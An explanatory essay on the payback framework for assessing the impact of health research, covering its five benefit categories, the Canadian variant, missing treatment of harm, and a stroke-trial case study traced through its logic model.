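# The payback framework for assessing research impact, in health and in AI safety

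## What the payback framework is for

The payback framework is a method for finding out what a piece of funded health research led to. Martin Buxton, an economist, and Stephen Hanney developed it at Brunel University in the mid-1990s, and research funders in many countries have since used it or built on it. An assessor follows a project from the first idea to any resulting change in policy, medical practice or people's health, and sorts any benefits into five kinds.

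The payback framework addresses a common problem for research funders, which is finding out what their research achieved beyond publications. England's Health Technology Assessment programme, for example, funds trials and reviews of treatments for the National Health Service (NHS). *Assessing the impact of England's National Health Service R&D Health Technology Assessment* (Raftery, Hanney and colleagues, 2009) examined what came of the projects the programme funded between 1993 and 2003, 204 of which were eligible for the survey. A programme of that size can list its papers without much trouble, but it is much harder to establish whether any hospital changed a treatment because of them, and whether patients did better as a result.

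### Research impact, and why citations do not measure it

Such a funder is looking for what is usually called research impact. Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues (2016), in *Research impact*, say that impact occurs when research generates benefits to health, the economy or culture in addition to building academic knowledge. The Research Excellence Framework of 2014, a national assessment of UK universities' research, defined impact as an effect beyond academia, including the avoidance of harm or waste. A London School of Economics handbook for social scientists uses a much stricter definition, under which an impact is a recorded or otherwise auditable occasion on which academic research influenced another person or organisation. A health minister citing a study in a decision would count under this definition, but a later fall in deaths would not, because too many other forces affect the death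 rate for anyone to trace the fall to a single piece of work.

Buxton and Hanney use "payback" to mean any benefit that an assessor can trace to a piece of research. Academic impact includes new knowledge, better-aimed future research and newly trained researchers. Wider impact includes changes to policy and products, to health and health services, and to the economy. Payback therefore includes the outcomes that the London handbook treats as untraceable. The framework assumes, at some risk, that close study of a particular project can sometimes connect it to a change in health, and much of the method is meant to reduce that risk.

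Citation counts are not enough to assess the impact of research because they record only how often other authors refer to a paper. In *Proposed methods for reviewing the outcomes of health research*, Hanney, Grant and colleagues (2004) accept them as a sign of influence among researchers, but doubt that bibliometrics (the counting of publications and citations) alone can reveal much about longer-term outcomes. Papers in basic-science journals also receive more citations on average than papers in clinical journals, so a ranking by citations could put a laboratory study above a trial that changed treatment. Some journals that practitioners read have no impact factor, the usual measure of how often a journal's articles are cited.

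Hanney and colleagues found in their pilot studies that the use of research can be difficult to trace. In one, a database search found a clinical guideline that cited the project, but the research team did not know about the citation. In another, only interviews revealed that the research was informing local guidelines and care pathways, which citation indexes barely capture. The UK's Medical Research Council had already considered making more use of bibliometrics in reviewing its major long-term programmes. Its steering group decided against routine use because it judged that the counts would add too little to peer review.

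### Where the framework came from

In 1993 the NHS's director of research and development wanted a way to justify spending health service money on research by showing its benefits. He asked Buxton, who directed Brunel's Health Economics Research Group, to look into it, and Buxton recruited Hanney. This is Brunel University's own account, from *How the development and application of techniques for assessing the payback*, which it submitted to the 2014 assessment as evidence of its impact.

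NHS research had to be justified because its money came out of the wider health service budget. Buxton, Croxson and Hanney (1999), in *Assessing the Payback from Health R&D*, identify patient care as the direct opportunity cost. Reforms also opened part of the research budget to competition, so officials needed a way to compare the likely benefits of rival uses. There was similar pressure in the United States, where a 1993 law made evaluation a formal requirement for government-supported agencies, including the National Institutes of Health.

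The first product was a two-volume preliminary report to the Department of Health, Buxton and Hanney (1994), in *Assessing payback from Department of Health Research and Development*, with the whole second volume given over to eight case studies. The paper that later users cite as the framework's source followed in 1996 under the title *How can payback from health services research be assessed?*

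The framework has two parts. One is a list of five payback categories: knowledge; research targeting and capacity building; informing policy and product development; health and health sector benefits; and broader economic benefits. The other is a logic model, a diagram of the steps by which inputs should lead to outputs and then to outcomes. It divides a project into seven stages, from the choice of topic to the final gains, and marks two points where researchers meet funders or users. Hanney and colleagues describe the model as an aid to assessment and do not claim that it shows exactly how research comes to be used. Real projects can return to earlier stages, and some clinicians adopt a finding before it appears in any guideline.

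In 2004 a team that included Buxton and Hanney adapted the framework for the Arthritis Research Campaign, a British medical charity that spent almost £22 million in 2001–02. The charity had approached the research institute RAND Europe about assessing the long-term outcomes of its grants. Buxton and Hanney had devised the framework for health services research, but much of the charity's research was basic science on topics that the investigators had chosen themselves. The charity also wanted a strong pool of arthritis researchers who could win money from the big general funders. The team interviewed six people who had played various roles in the charity, amended the framework, and tried it on three pilot cases before a full study of 16. The amended framework gave explicit attention to career development. It also added product development to an existing category, so that it could record a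 contribution to a new drug. *Assessing the impact of healthcare research*, a later review of such frameworks, lists that category under its 1996 name, "political and administrative benefits".

Arthritis also shows why a broad list of benefits matters. Two classic economic studies of medical research identified it as a field where research might have comparatively little effect on mortality. An assessor who counted only lives saved would miss most of what patients stand to gain, which is less pain and more mobility.

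### Payback is not a sum of money

*Using the payback framework to evaluate the outcomes of pilot projects*, an application of the framework from the US state of Georgia, uses "payback" to mean the desired outcomes that a study produces from its inputs of time, money and knowledge. The name misleads people because it suggests money, but nobody has to put a price on these outcomes. A payback assessment can properly end with the finding that a project trained two researchers and changed a guideline.

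The payback framework is easily confused with estimates of research returns in money, because the Brunel group has produced those too. In a 2008 study with RAND Europe and the Office of Health Economics, it calculated that every pound invested in cardiovascular research yields benefits worth about 39 pence a year. About 9 pence of that comes from better health, after the costs of delivering care, and the rest is an allowance for gains to the wider economy. The team assumed that health gains follow investment by 17 years and that UK research deserved credit for 17% of them. Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that such figures look exact but depend on qualitative judgements like these. Estimates in money also tend to cover all the research on a disease, or a whole national budget, whereas a payback assessment generally begins with a particular funded project.

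### What an assessment can be used for

*Assessing the payback from health research* (Buxton, 2007), presented at a symposium on health research in Hong Kong, gives several reasons for a funder to assess payback. The funder can account for money already spent and help to show that further investment would be a good use of public or charitable funds. It can also learn which research to favour and how to manage research so that more comes of it, which would base research management on evidence, as people now expect of medicine. These purposes can be called accountability, advocacy and learning, and they favour different study designs.

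A funder evaluating research for accountability has to ask about every project it paid for, including those that led nowhere, and will accept thin information on each. The Health Technology Assessment study took roughly this approach, surveying the lead investigators of all the projects and adding sixteen detailed case studies. A cheaper approach is to work mainly from documents. An expert panel did this for public health projects funded by the European Union, and used interviews only for projects that had done particularly well or badly. The panel could cover all 70 completed projects without surveying the researchers, but Hanney, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017), in *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes*, observe that this approach is poor at capturing later impacts.

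Advocacy needs only a few good examples. One of the Arthritis Research Campaign's four objectives was to find "good news stories" for public engagement and fundraising, and the team thought it desirable to concentrate on research with a reasonable chance of having had some impact. The charity also wanted to document outcomes, compare ways of funding research, and identify what helps findings reach practice. These aims are slightly at odds, because cases picked for their promise illustrate what research can do but are less useful for explaining why other research achieved nothing.

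A monetary estimate may be more useful for political advocacy than a case study. In 2010, when the British government was preparing major spending cuts, medical charities and public funders cited the 39-pence study to defend the research budget. Brunel University quotes a senior official in the Department of Health who called the study an important factor in convincing the government to protect science spending. This testimony deserves some caution, because it comes from people who had wanted that result and the university gathered it to claim credit. It also concerns only the monetary estimate, so it is little evidence of whether case studies built on the framework would have persuaded the Treasury.

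Learning is the most demanding use of the framework. Buxton and colleagues told the Department of Health in 1999 that managing a portfolio of research takes more detailed information than justifying it. They proposed sending a questionnaire, perhaps yearly, to every lead researcher, research centre and individual award holder, then gathering data from external databases, and then studying a sample more closely, partly to check what the researchers had reported. To guide decisions, the department would also have to compare the same output across projects, find a way to add up different kinds of benefit, and possibly ask researchers how much of each result to credit to each funder. A funder that only wants to show that its programme produced something worthwhile can leave most of this out.

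A full case study combines interviews, documents and independent checks of the claims. Greenhalgh and colleagues accept that many funders cannot afford this for every project and do not always need it. Buxton, describing his group's practice, says the combination of methods should reflect the resources available and the issues that interest the particular funder.

### How widely it is used

The best measure of the framework's spread comes from a review for the Health Technology Assessment programme. Raftery et al. (2016) searched eight databases for work published since 2005 and selected 161 papers, which contained more than 20 models for assessing impact and 110 studies that applied them. Twenty-seven of these studies drew at least partly on the payback framework. That was far more than for any other approach, but at about a quarter of the studies, it was not enough to make the framework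 a standard method. A review of the years from 1990 to mid-2005 had found only 41 applied studies, so the field had grown quickly.

Hanney co-wrote the 2016 review, which recommended that the programme keep using his framework, so it helps that a separate group reached the same ranking. *A narrative review of research impact assessment models and methods* (Milat, Bauman and Redman, 2015) identified 16 models and found that the payback model was used most often. The count of 27 also leaves out some frameworks derived from the payback framework. The Canadian Academy of Health Sciences based its own framework on Buxton and Hanney's, and six of the 110 studies used that version.

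These counts are now old, since Raftery's database search dates from August 2014. Hanney (2026), who has retired from Brunel, gives a more recent account in *Steve Hanney Introduction and role of impact assessment*, a message he posted to the health information forum HIFA on 24 July. He writes that many others have taken up the framework over 30 years and in many countries. He adds that there are now many alternatives, which he and a colleague from Alberta had reviewed for a workshop at the research charity Wellcome in April. *Supporting evidence-informed policy*, a Thai study also from 2026, shows the framework in current use. It keeps all five categories and adapts them to decisions about which medicines the country's public system will pay for. However, the framework faces stronger competition than it did. *Approaches and tools to measure individual-level research experience, activities,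 and outcomes*, a 2025 review, identifies an American scheme, the Translational Science Benefits Model, as a common approach, with more than 50 publications citing it. Some of those publications may not have applied the model, but a new count might well look different from the one made in 2016.

Hanney also writes in his message that, based on all these assessments, research seems more likely to inform decisions when its future users help to set the agenda. He gives the "admittedly exceptional" example of a Ghanaian-Dutch programme in which 17 of 18 studies initiated by their users led to action.

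Comparing the payback framework with two of the alternatives shows what sort of tool Buxton and Hanney made. The Research Impact Framework, which came second in the 2016 count with seven studies, is a simple checklist that academics devised for reviewing their own work. It prompts researchers to think about a wider range of effects on society, but its designers did not intend it for formal assessments by outsiders, and most of the seven studies combined it with another framework. The Research Excellence Framework is an official exercise in which panels of academics and research users score universities. In 2014 impact counted for 20% of the total score, and universities argued for theirs in four-page case studies that linked research since 1993 to effects between 2008 and 2013. Universities chose which successes to present, whereas a payback assessment can start from any project a funder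 has supported and may find that nothing came of it. However, *Four centuries on from Bacon*, a paper on health research systems, quotes a memorandum to Parliament in which the body that designed the university exercise named work using the payback framework among the evidence behind its proposals.

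## Sorting benefits into the five categories

The five payback categories separate different kinds of benefit. A doctorate and a fall in deaths from heart attacks both count as payback, but it makes little sense to add them together. The categories also serve as a checklist, because the assessor has to look for every kind of benefit before concluding that a project produced none.

*Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* (Wooding, Hanney and colleagues, 2014) applied the categories to 29 case studies of heart and stroke research in Australia, Canada and the UK, at least 14 years after the projects began. All 29 projects had added to knowledge and helped later research in some way. Twenty-three had informed a policy or product, 19 had contributed to better health or health services, and 10 had brought wider economic benefits. The team chose a balance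 of promising and unpromising projects, so a funder should not expect the same proportions across all the research it funds. The falling numbers suggest that the later kinds of benefit are harder to achieve, or at least harder to trace.

### Knowledge

This category covers research findings recorded in journal articles, books, reports, conference presentations and patent applications. One of the Canadian projects, on muscle growth in the blood vessels of rats with high blood pressure, produced 16 articles that other papers cited 849 times.

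The easiest indicator is a count of publications, but the count depends heavily on which publications the assessor includes. *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom* (Gomes and Stavropoulou, 2019) reports an average of 2.93 publications per project from the first ten years of England's Health Technology Assessment programme, or 1.98 without the programme's own monographs.

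The Canadian Academy of Health Sciences' *CAHS Menu of Preferred Indicators and Metrics of Impact* (2009), which accompanies a Canadian adaptation of the framework, calls such counts a poor indicator by themselves. It recommends comparing a group's citations with the world average for the discipline, but not an individual researcher's, because individuals usually have too few papers. A group's average can still hide wide variation between papers. In the Georgia study of pilot projects, *Using the payback framework to evaluate the outcomes of pilot projects*, 52 papers were cited on average 1.66 times as often as expected for their field and year, but individual papers ranged from zero to 4.91 times the expected rate.

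### Research targeting and capacity building

Research can also make later research better. It can show which questions are worth asking next, train people, advance their careers, and improve a country's ability to use findings from elsewhere. A British project on blood clotting and recurrent stroke supported two PhDs and a medical doctorate, and assembled a group of patients and controls that became the basis for a stream of further work.

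Degrees are a crude but usable indicator. In the Health Technology Assessment survey, 28 of 133 completed questionnaires reported qualifications that staff had gained or expected to gain through the project. Promotions are a more doubtful indicator. Researchers had been promoted in eight of the 16 case studies, but some might well have been promoted anyway. The ability to absorb other people's research is even harder to document. *The feasibility of determining the impact of primary health care research projects* (Kalucy and colleagues, 2009) found information on it for only one of four Australian projects.

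Follow-on funding belongs in this category, because a further grant is a sign that somebody thought the findings worth pursuing. It should not be treated as a financial return, because it is an input to more research and another funder had to provide it. The Georgia programme had awarded almost $14.6 million in pilot grants by 2020, some of which led to follow-on grants worth more than $145 million, and the evaluation nevertheless calls this a monetary return on investment of more than 10 to 1. *Systematic review of methods for evaluating healthcare research economic impact* (Yazdizadeh, Majdzadeh and Salmasian, 2010) describes a study that listed funds attracted for future research among the economic benefits. Follow-on money from a domestic funder does not make the country richer, although money from abroad has a better claim to count as an economic benefit.

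Hanney and colleagues suggest recording the source of follow-on funding as well as the amount. The source mattered to the Arthritis Research Campaign, which wanted to draw the general funders into its field. In the Health Technology Assessment survey, 61 projects (46%) won further funding, but Gomes and Stavropoulou could not tell whether it came from other bodies or from the programme itself. Double counting is also a risk, according to the Canadian menu, since several funders often support the same researcher and each could claim the new grant.

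### Policy and product development

Hanney and colleagues define policymaking broadly, as choices by people in authority that have a special status within the group they apply to. This definition includes national guidelines, a hospital's audit criteria and training curricula. A British project on language disorders after strokes in the right side of the brain informed national guidelines, the curriculum of a speech therapy school and a leaflet for patients.

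Local guidelines count as policy, although the assessor should record how many services they cover. One doctor's decision to change a treatment does not count, because it does not bind anyone else.

Systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on a question, are harder to classify because they are themselves research. Hanney and colleagues treat a project's inclusion in a review as a secondary output, on a level with a guideline, because it may lead to further use. This seems right, as guideline panels often work from reviews. The same review will also appear in the project's citation count, so an assessor who reports both should say that they overlap. If the funder paid for the review itself, the review is a knowledge output, and a citation of it in the protocol for a new trial is evidence of better targeting.

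Policies and products share a category because neither helps anyone until people adopt it. Patients gain nothing from a guideline that doctors ignore or a new drug that nobody prescribes, so a project can do well in this category and have no effect on health. A project can also be useful to industry without producing anything that counts in this category. In one of the arthritis pilot studies, the research had informed a good deal of further work by companies, but no product had come of it. The team could give it considerable credit for informing research and record that its later effects were limited.

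The Canadian menu ranks three sources of information for indicators, from best to worst: published documents that cite the research, surveys of decision-makers about what influenced them, and the researchers' own reports. It recommends using a lower-ranked source only when better information is not readily available. The Georgia study included an example of the best kind, a British guideline on patients with several conditions, which cited two publications from one pilot project.

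### Health and health sector benefits

The health and health sector benefits category covers improvements in people's health and in the health service, such as lower costs, better delivery of care and fairer access. The study of Heartstart Scotland, a scheme that put automated defibrillators in all of Scotland's ambulances, informed ambulance policy in Scotland and England. Wooding and colleagues credit the study with an important contribution to survival after cardiac arrest outside hospital.

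A common measure of health gain is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which values each year of life from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. The Canadian menu recommends it partly because QALYs relate to particular treatments, which are easier to trace to research than a national death rate. Hanney and colleagues outline how to estimate the overall gain from the number of people who could benefit, the share who receive the treatment, and the benefit to each. If 10,000 people could benefit, 40% of them get the treatment and each gains 0.05 QALYs, the treatment's total gain is 200 QALYs. How much of that gain to credit to one research project is a separate judgement.

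A saving counts as a benefit only if it has happened, either as cash or as staff and beds released for other valuable uses. It may also have moved costs to someone else. If research leads a hospital to send patients home sooner, the hospital saves money, but community nurses or relatives may take on the work. The benefit is the hospital's saving minus their costs.

The Georgia evaluation shows how easy it is to put savings in the wrong category. Its investigators often mentioned possible savings from fewer medical errors and less surgery, and the evaluation reports these as economic benefits. Savings from cheaper care belong under health sector benefits, and savings that researchers only hope for do not belong in any category yet.

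### Broader economic benefits

The economic category has two parts, one of which is the commercial use of research, which can create jobs, profits and exports. An Australian project that developed animal models of heart muscle disease contributed to its institute's decision to create a facility for genetically modified animals. That facility later informed the development of a commercial one, now a multi-million-dollar business that exports 80% of its services. Indicators of commercial use include licence income and the sales of companies founded on the research.

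The other part is the value of a healthier workforce, usually measured by how many fewer days people take off work. Economists often use a human capital approach, which values better health by what people go on to earn or produce. Hanney and colleagues think it is probably worth including but note that it favours research on people of working age. Many of those who suffer most from arthritis have retired, so a treatment that transformed their lives would add almost nothing to this part of the assessment.

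### Counting a benefit once

Days of work regained are the clearest example of a benefit that fits two categories. The payback framework puts them under the economy, whereas *Assessing the impact of healthcare research* lists them under health and health systems, and both choices are defensible. Wooding and colleagues describe a British project that contributed to better diagnosis and preventive care for Marfan syndrome, which affects perhaps 18,000 people in the UK. Patients now live longer, and because most of the extra years come at working age, some have been able to stay in their jobs.

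The extra years of life are a health benefit, and the work done in those years is an economic one. An assessor can describe both without counting anything twice. But adding their monetary values may count earnings twice, because the price put on a year of life may already include what the person would have earned. If it does, the assessor should not add the earnings separately.

A project can properly appear in several categories if one benefit led to another. With the Australian animal models, for example, an institute's decision came first and the export business later. Double counting occurs only when the same event is entered under more than one name, which is an easy mistake to make with patents. A patent application is a form of published knowledge, a drug developed from it is a product, and licence income is an economic benefit, but entering the patent itself in all three categories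 would be double counting.

### The Canadian version

A panel of the Canadian Academy of Health Sciences produced the most widely used adaptation of the framework. Twenty-three organisations sponsored the work, which cost $500,000 according to the Canadian Medical Association's journal, CMAJ. *Making an Impact* (2009), the academy's summary, explains that the sponsors wanted to know whether there was a "best way" to evaluate the impact of health research, and which measures to use.

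The panel considered over 300 existing indicators and produced a menu of 66. Assessors are meant to pick a set that suits their question and the level of the assessment, from a single researcher to a whole country, not use all of them. The menu also separates indicators with a direct link to research from those without one. Waiting times and disease prevalence are useful to know, but connecting them to research takes additional studies.

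The Canadian version also has five categories: advancing knowledge, building capacity, informing decision-making, health impacts, and economic and social benefits. These are similar to the original categories but group some benefits differently. The last category includes cultural outcomes and public understanding of science. Citations in successful grant applications count as informing decision-making, because a funder is deciding what to support. Buxton and Hanney would treat them as a sign of better-targeted research.

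The most important difference is how the two versions treat clinicians. The Canadian decision-making category combines policy with the choices of individual doctors and nurses. The payback framework collects information on clinicians' choices separately because, as Greenhalgh and colleagues explain, a measurable change in their behaviour contributes indirectly to better health. It treats the change as adoption, a stage on the way to a benefit.

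The choice of version can change the headline result. In a Catalan assessment that used the Canadian version, 40 of 70 researchers said that their results had changed decisions. Twenty-nine reported changes in clinical practice and 16 reported changes in organisations or policy; some reported both. The Canadian category therefore gives a success rate of 57%. Under the payback framework, only the 16 would count as having informed policy, which is 23%, and the changes in practice would count as adoption. Both figures describe the same research, so a funder should check which version each study used before comparing "policy impact" across studies.

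The Canadian approach gives visible credit to research that clinicians take up without waiting for a guideline. The payback framework makes it easier to see when a guideline has changed nothing, and it leaves open whether a change in practice is good for patients.

### Harm

All five categories are kinds of benefit, so the assessor has no category for harm, such as when research leads to a worse treatment or frightens people away from a good one. Most research assessment has this problem. The definition of impact in *Assessing the impact of healthcare research*, for instance, includes only a "benefit" or "positive influence".

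Derrick and Benneworth (2019), in *Grimpact: time to acknowledge the dark side of the impact agenda*, call this an implicit optimism, and use "grimpact" for cases in which research harms society. They partly blame public and political pressure for research to justify its cost, which leads people to treat any change they can measure as positive. Izzi and Murray (2019), writing about international development, observe that in most discussions people treat having no impact as the worst possible outcome.

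*Towards characterising negative impact* (Derrick, Faria and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of grimpact, which it defines as effects that reduce overall welfare or the ability of particular groups to live fulfilled lives. One of its three cases is the 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that implied a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Vaccination in the UK fell to 80%, below the 95% needed for herd immunity, and the journal did not retract the paper until 2010. The other two cases are the use of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and the economic research that supported financial deregulation before the crash of 2008.

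Derrick and colleagues find some misconduct in all three cases and conclude that grimpact results from people breaking academic norms, more than from anything in the research itself. Three cases chosen for being extreme cannot establish that, or show how often research does harm. Honest research can also do harm, for example when a sound trial leads doctors to use a treatment on patients unlike those in the trial.

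Existing assessments don't help much with that question either. All 13 British studies that Gomes and Stavropoulou reviewed found a positive impact, and all were at least partly funded by the organisation they were assessing. In seven, there was also a high risk that the authors had selected projects likely to have done well. Studies like these would be unlikely to find harm, though it may also be true that British health research rarely does any.

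There is no need to abandon the five categories to deal with this. Reed and colleagues, in a paper for the journal *Research Policy*, already define impact evaluation as covering both positive and negative effects. An assessor could add a column for harm beside the benefits:

| Category | Possible harm | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | False findings that other researchers rely on | Retractions and failed replications |
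| Research targeting and capacity building | Money and people diverted to a false lead | Later studies done mainly to check the claim |
| Policy and product development | A guideline or product based on a mistaken or misapplied finding | Reversed guidelines and withdrawn products |
| Health and health sector | Injury, loss of effective care, less equal access | Reports of side effects; treatment and vaccination rates |
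| Broader economy | Lost work, or costs moved to families and employers | Sickness records and surveys of carers |

For the vaccine paper, an assessor in 2000 could have recorded an article in a leading journal and a burst of new research as benefits. The harm column would have included the fall in vaccination and the diversion of resources from other work on autism. Derrick and colleagues accept that the paper's exact share in the fall is hard to quantify, but this is equally true of research's share in most of the health gains that assessors already record.

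An assessment should report harms and benefits separately because they often fall on different people. A new service may improve average health but leave rural patients worse off, which a single net figure would hide. Unwelcome findings do not count as harms. A trial that shows a popular treatment to be useless may embarrass its makers, but it belongs with the benefits because it spares patients the treatment.

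Getting anyone to fill in the column is harder. Researchers have little reason to report harm from their work, and they may not know about it. The assessor would also have to ask patients, practitioners and critics of the research, and do so for every project, not only those that have already caused a scandal. If a project's entry is empty, the assessor should record whether anyone looked for harm.

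## Following a project through the stages

An assessor uses the logic model to decide where to look for each kind of benefit. Its seven stages are numbered 0 to 6, with interface A after stage 0 and interface B after stage 3. Most of the questions below come from the 2004 paper by Hanney and colleagues.

| Step | What the assessor asks | Records that could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 0: topic identification | Who saw the need for the research, and what did people already know? | Earlier papers and proposals; the funder's list of priorities |
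| Interface A: project specification and selection | How did the idea become a funded project, and did the funder or reviewers change it? | Call for tenders; application; referees' reports |
| Stage 1: inputs | What money, staff and experience went in, and who supplied them? | Award letter; accounts; acknowledgements in papers |
| Stage 2: research process | Did the methods work, and did future users take part? | Progress reports; steering group minutes |
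| Stage 3: primary outputs | What did the project find, and whom did it train? | Publication databases; degrees; later grants |
| Interface B: dissemination | How did the findings reach people who might use them? | Lists of talks; media coverage; training days |
| Stage 4: secondary outputs | Which policies or products drew on the research? | Guidelines and their references; company documents |
| Stage 5: adoption | Did practitioners or the public change what they do? | Clinical audits; prescribing and sales figures |
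| Stage 6: final outcomes | Did health, health services or the economy gain? | Trial results combined with take-up figures; costs; sickness absence |

Interviews can help at every step, mainly because they lead the assessor to documents that no database search would find.

A trial of stroke care shows how the model is used. It is the first of sixteen case studies in *An assessment of the impact of the NHS Health Technology Assessment Programme* (Hanney, Buxton and colleagues, 2007), which lists it among the projects with the most impact. Most projects leave much less evidence of impact.

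### From a clinical problem to a funded trial

In the early 1990s stroke was reputed to be the most expensive single disorder in general hospitals. Studies were beginning to show that patients did better under an organised stroke service than on an ordinary medical ward, but it was unclear what form the service should take. There was also pressure to treat more people at home. Lalit Kalra, who became the trial's chief investigator, proposed comparing the options, but an NHS research programme on cardiovascular disease and stroke turned the proposal down. The Health Technology Assessment programme then invited tenders on much the same question.

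The programme's file would begin with that call for tenders, so an assessor who relied on it might conclude that the funder had thought of the topic. The rejected proposal shows that the researchers were already working on it. The funder also contributed by selecting the topic, since the programme considers over 1,000 suggestions a year and, on figures from 2005, commissions work on only 1–3% of them.

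The origin of the topic affects what the assessor asks at interface A. If the idea was the researcher's own, this interface is mostly peer review. If the funder chose the topic, the assessor also needs to check whether capable researchers wanted to work on it and whether their project design still met the original need. The stroke trial's topic came partly from the researchers and partly from the funder, which made selection easy. Kalra's team made a few additions to the existing proposal, and the programme accepted it.

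Selection can improve a project or damage it. For a trial of acupuncture for back pain, the programme's panel asked whether the results might depend on the individual acupuncturist. The team raised the planned number of patients from 200 to 240 and assigned two-thirds of them to acupuncture, so that each acupuncturist would treat enough patients to test this. In a trial of support for new mothers in disadvantaged areas, the programme encouraged the researchers to add a third arm that nobody had properly piloted, and this eventually weakened the whole study. An assessor who knew only the published results would probably blame the researchers. Such details tend to come out in interviews. *The feasibility of determining the impact of primary health care research projects* reports that interview questions about the two interfaces produced rich information on how projects came to have effects.

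The stroke trial received £499,778, which paid for a doctor, a physiotherapist, an occupational therapist, and help with economics and statistics. The local health trust and social services department supplied more staff, so the trial cost more than the grant, and the programme was not the only contributor to its results.

### The trial and its results

At stage 2 the assessor looks for practical problems, since they may explain why nobody used the findings later. The stroke trial ran from October 1995 to March 1998. The team randomised 457 of the 979 patients on a local stroke register, leaving out people with severe strokes. Of these, 152 went to a stroke unit, a ward with round-the-clock specialist care. Another 152 went to general wards, where a visiting stroke team advised the staff. The remaining 153 stayed at home under the care of a GP and a stroke specialist, with up to three months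 of extra support. About a third of the home group had to go into hospital.

| One year after the stroke | Stroke unit | Stroke team on general wards | Home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead or in institutional care | 14% | 30% | 24% |
| Alive without severe disability | 85% | 66% | 71% |
| Average cost per patient | £11,450 | £9,527 | £6,840 |

In the stroke unit, 9% of patients died, compared with 23% under the stroke team. The unit cost the most per patient, but its cost per day of life was £37.98, below the stroke team's £50.90 and no different from that of home care. Kalra's team concluded that the stroke unit was more cost-effective than either alternative.

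These findings are the main primary output. The team published them in two papers in *The Lancet* and two in the specialist journal *Stroke*. The main *Lancet* paper, from 2000, had 65 citations by the time of the assessment. The funder's database lacked one paper from each journal, so a count based on its records would have missed half of the main articles. The trial also contributed to a medical doctorate and a master's degree. Kalra went on to do two more studies, one of which had £260,000 in funding and drew moderately on the trial.

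### From journals to guidelines

Dissemination usually means something more active than publishing a paper. Kalra's team gave about ten talks to academic audiences, and others to health professionals and patients. But the findings probably spread furthest through a systematic review of stroke units by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The trial was one of only five studies in the review with outcome data on different forms of organised stroke care, and the only one to compare a dedicated ward with a mobile team. A citation count would record this as one citation, but Hanney and colleagues could tell that it mattered because they read the passages that cited the trial.

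They did the same with guidelines, the secondary outputs here. Scottish guidelines from 2002 cite the Cochrane review in support of stroke units, but rely mainly on the trial in recommending hospital care over home care for patients who need help with daily activities. In England, the Royal College of Physicians' guidelines cite both the trial and the review, and place the trial's evidence in the strongest category. Guidelines from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense cite both *Lancet* papers. The second is one of only two sources for their recommendation on organised rehabilitation in hospital.

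The case study also claims some influence on a 2001 national plan for older people's services in England, which recommends specialist stroke teams. This claim is weaker because the plan cites the Cochrane review but not the trial, so readers cannot tell from its text whether the trial made any difference. The Scottish guideline is much better evidence because it shows which study each recommendation depends on.

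### From guidelines to patients

At stage 5 the records become sparse. A national audit in 2004 found that the share of stroke patients treated in a stroke unit had risen from 36% to 47%. Policy plausibly contributed, because the national plan carried considerable weight and audits checked whether hospitals complied with it. But the audit shows only that more patients went to stroke units, which may have been spreading anyway. The trial could also have slowed a move towards home care, an effect on practice that would be very hard to find in any record because it consists of something that did not happen.

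The case study gives no figure for stage 6. Hanney and colleagues think it almost certain that the trial led to some health gain but say this is "much more difficult to measure". Raftery and colleagues, in their shorter account of the trial, say only that a health gain is a reasonable suggestion.

An assessor could make a rough estimate by assuming that the difference in deaths between the stroke unit and the stroke team held everywhere. For every 10,000 patients who moved from a stroke team's care to a stroke unit, about 1,400 fewer would then die within a year. The gain could have been larger, because many of the patients who moved into stroke units may have come from wards with no stroke team at all. The estimate could also be wrong because the trial excluded severe strokes and a new unit in another hospital may not have matched the one in the trial. The calculation also doesn't measure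 how many of those moves the trial caused. The wider economy probably regained few working days, since the patients' average age was 76.

Other case studies also have little evidence at the same point. A £69,000 review of treatments for dyspepsia (persistent indigestion) contributed to national guidelines in England, and its principal investigator became the technical lead of the group that wrote them. Scottish and American recommendations also drew on the review. But the assessors found very little evidence that doctors had applied the findings, or of what had happened to patients. One reason is that doctors, unlike guideline writers, don't list their sources. Finding nothing at stage 5 may only mean that nobody has collected the data.

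### How the categories fit the stages

The first two payback categories, "knowledge" and "research targeting and capacity building", make up the primary outputs of stage 3. Policy and product development belongs to stage 4, and the health and economic benefits belong to stage 6. No category corresponds to stages 0 to 2, because the work has not yet produced anything, or to the adoption stage, because a change in practice is not yet a benefit. Hanney and colleagues call these matches "broad correlations" and accept that they cannot tie every category to a stage.

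A trial of psychological treatment for insomnia shows the difficulty. After the trial, two national bodies gave £45,000 for a project to train counsellors in the treatment. The grant counts under research targeting, at stage 3, because it is follow-on funding. The case study treats the decision to set up the courses, and their curriculum, as a policy development at stage 4. The counsellors then used the treatment with patients in the East Midlands, which counts as adoption. This all came from one continuous piece of work by the same people, but the assessor has to divide it between three stages.

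Systematic reviews are also assigned to different stages. Inclusion in one normally counts as a secondary output, but the stroke case study lists the Cochrane review under dissemination. Either is reasonable as long as the assessor does the same for every project. Otherwise, of two projects with the same record, only one will appear to have influenced policy.

Some effects occur at a particular stage but fit none of the framework's categories. The Australian assessment of primary care projects found that doing the research had strengthened relationships between the researchers and their communities and opened channels for later work to have an effect. This happened during stage 2, where the framework places no benefits, and the assessors suggested it might be an additional kind of impact.

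### Feedback loops and a shortcut

The model's diagram shows the stages in a row. A stock of knowledge sits above them, and researchers draw on it for ideas and add their findings to it. The political, professional and industrial environment sits below, together with wider society. Feedback paths lead from later stages back to earlier ones.

The most common loop runs from findings to new research. The dyspepsia review identified gaps in the evidence, and members of its team then won £800,000 from the Medical Research Council for a trial to address them. A loop can also start from policy. Evaluators call the National Screening Committee, which advises on screening in the UK, a "policy customer", meaning a body that needs research findings for its decisions and is in a position to act on them. The committee describes itself as sitting "at the end of the R&D conveyor belt", but it is also at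 the beginning, because it identifies topics for new research.

Clinicians who do not wait for a guideline take the shortcut from the research process and the primary outputs straight to adoption. A hospital that opened a stroke unit in 2000 because its consultants had read *The Lancet* would have taken this route. Nobody knows how much of the rise from 36% to 47% happened this way.

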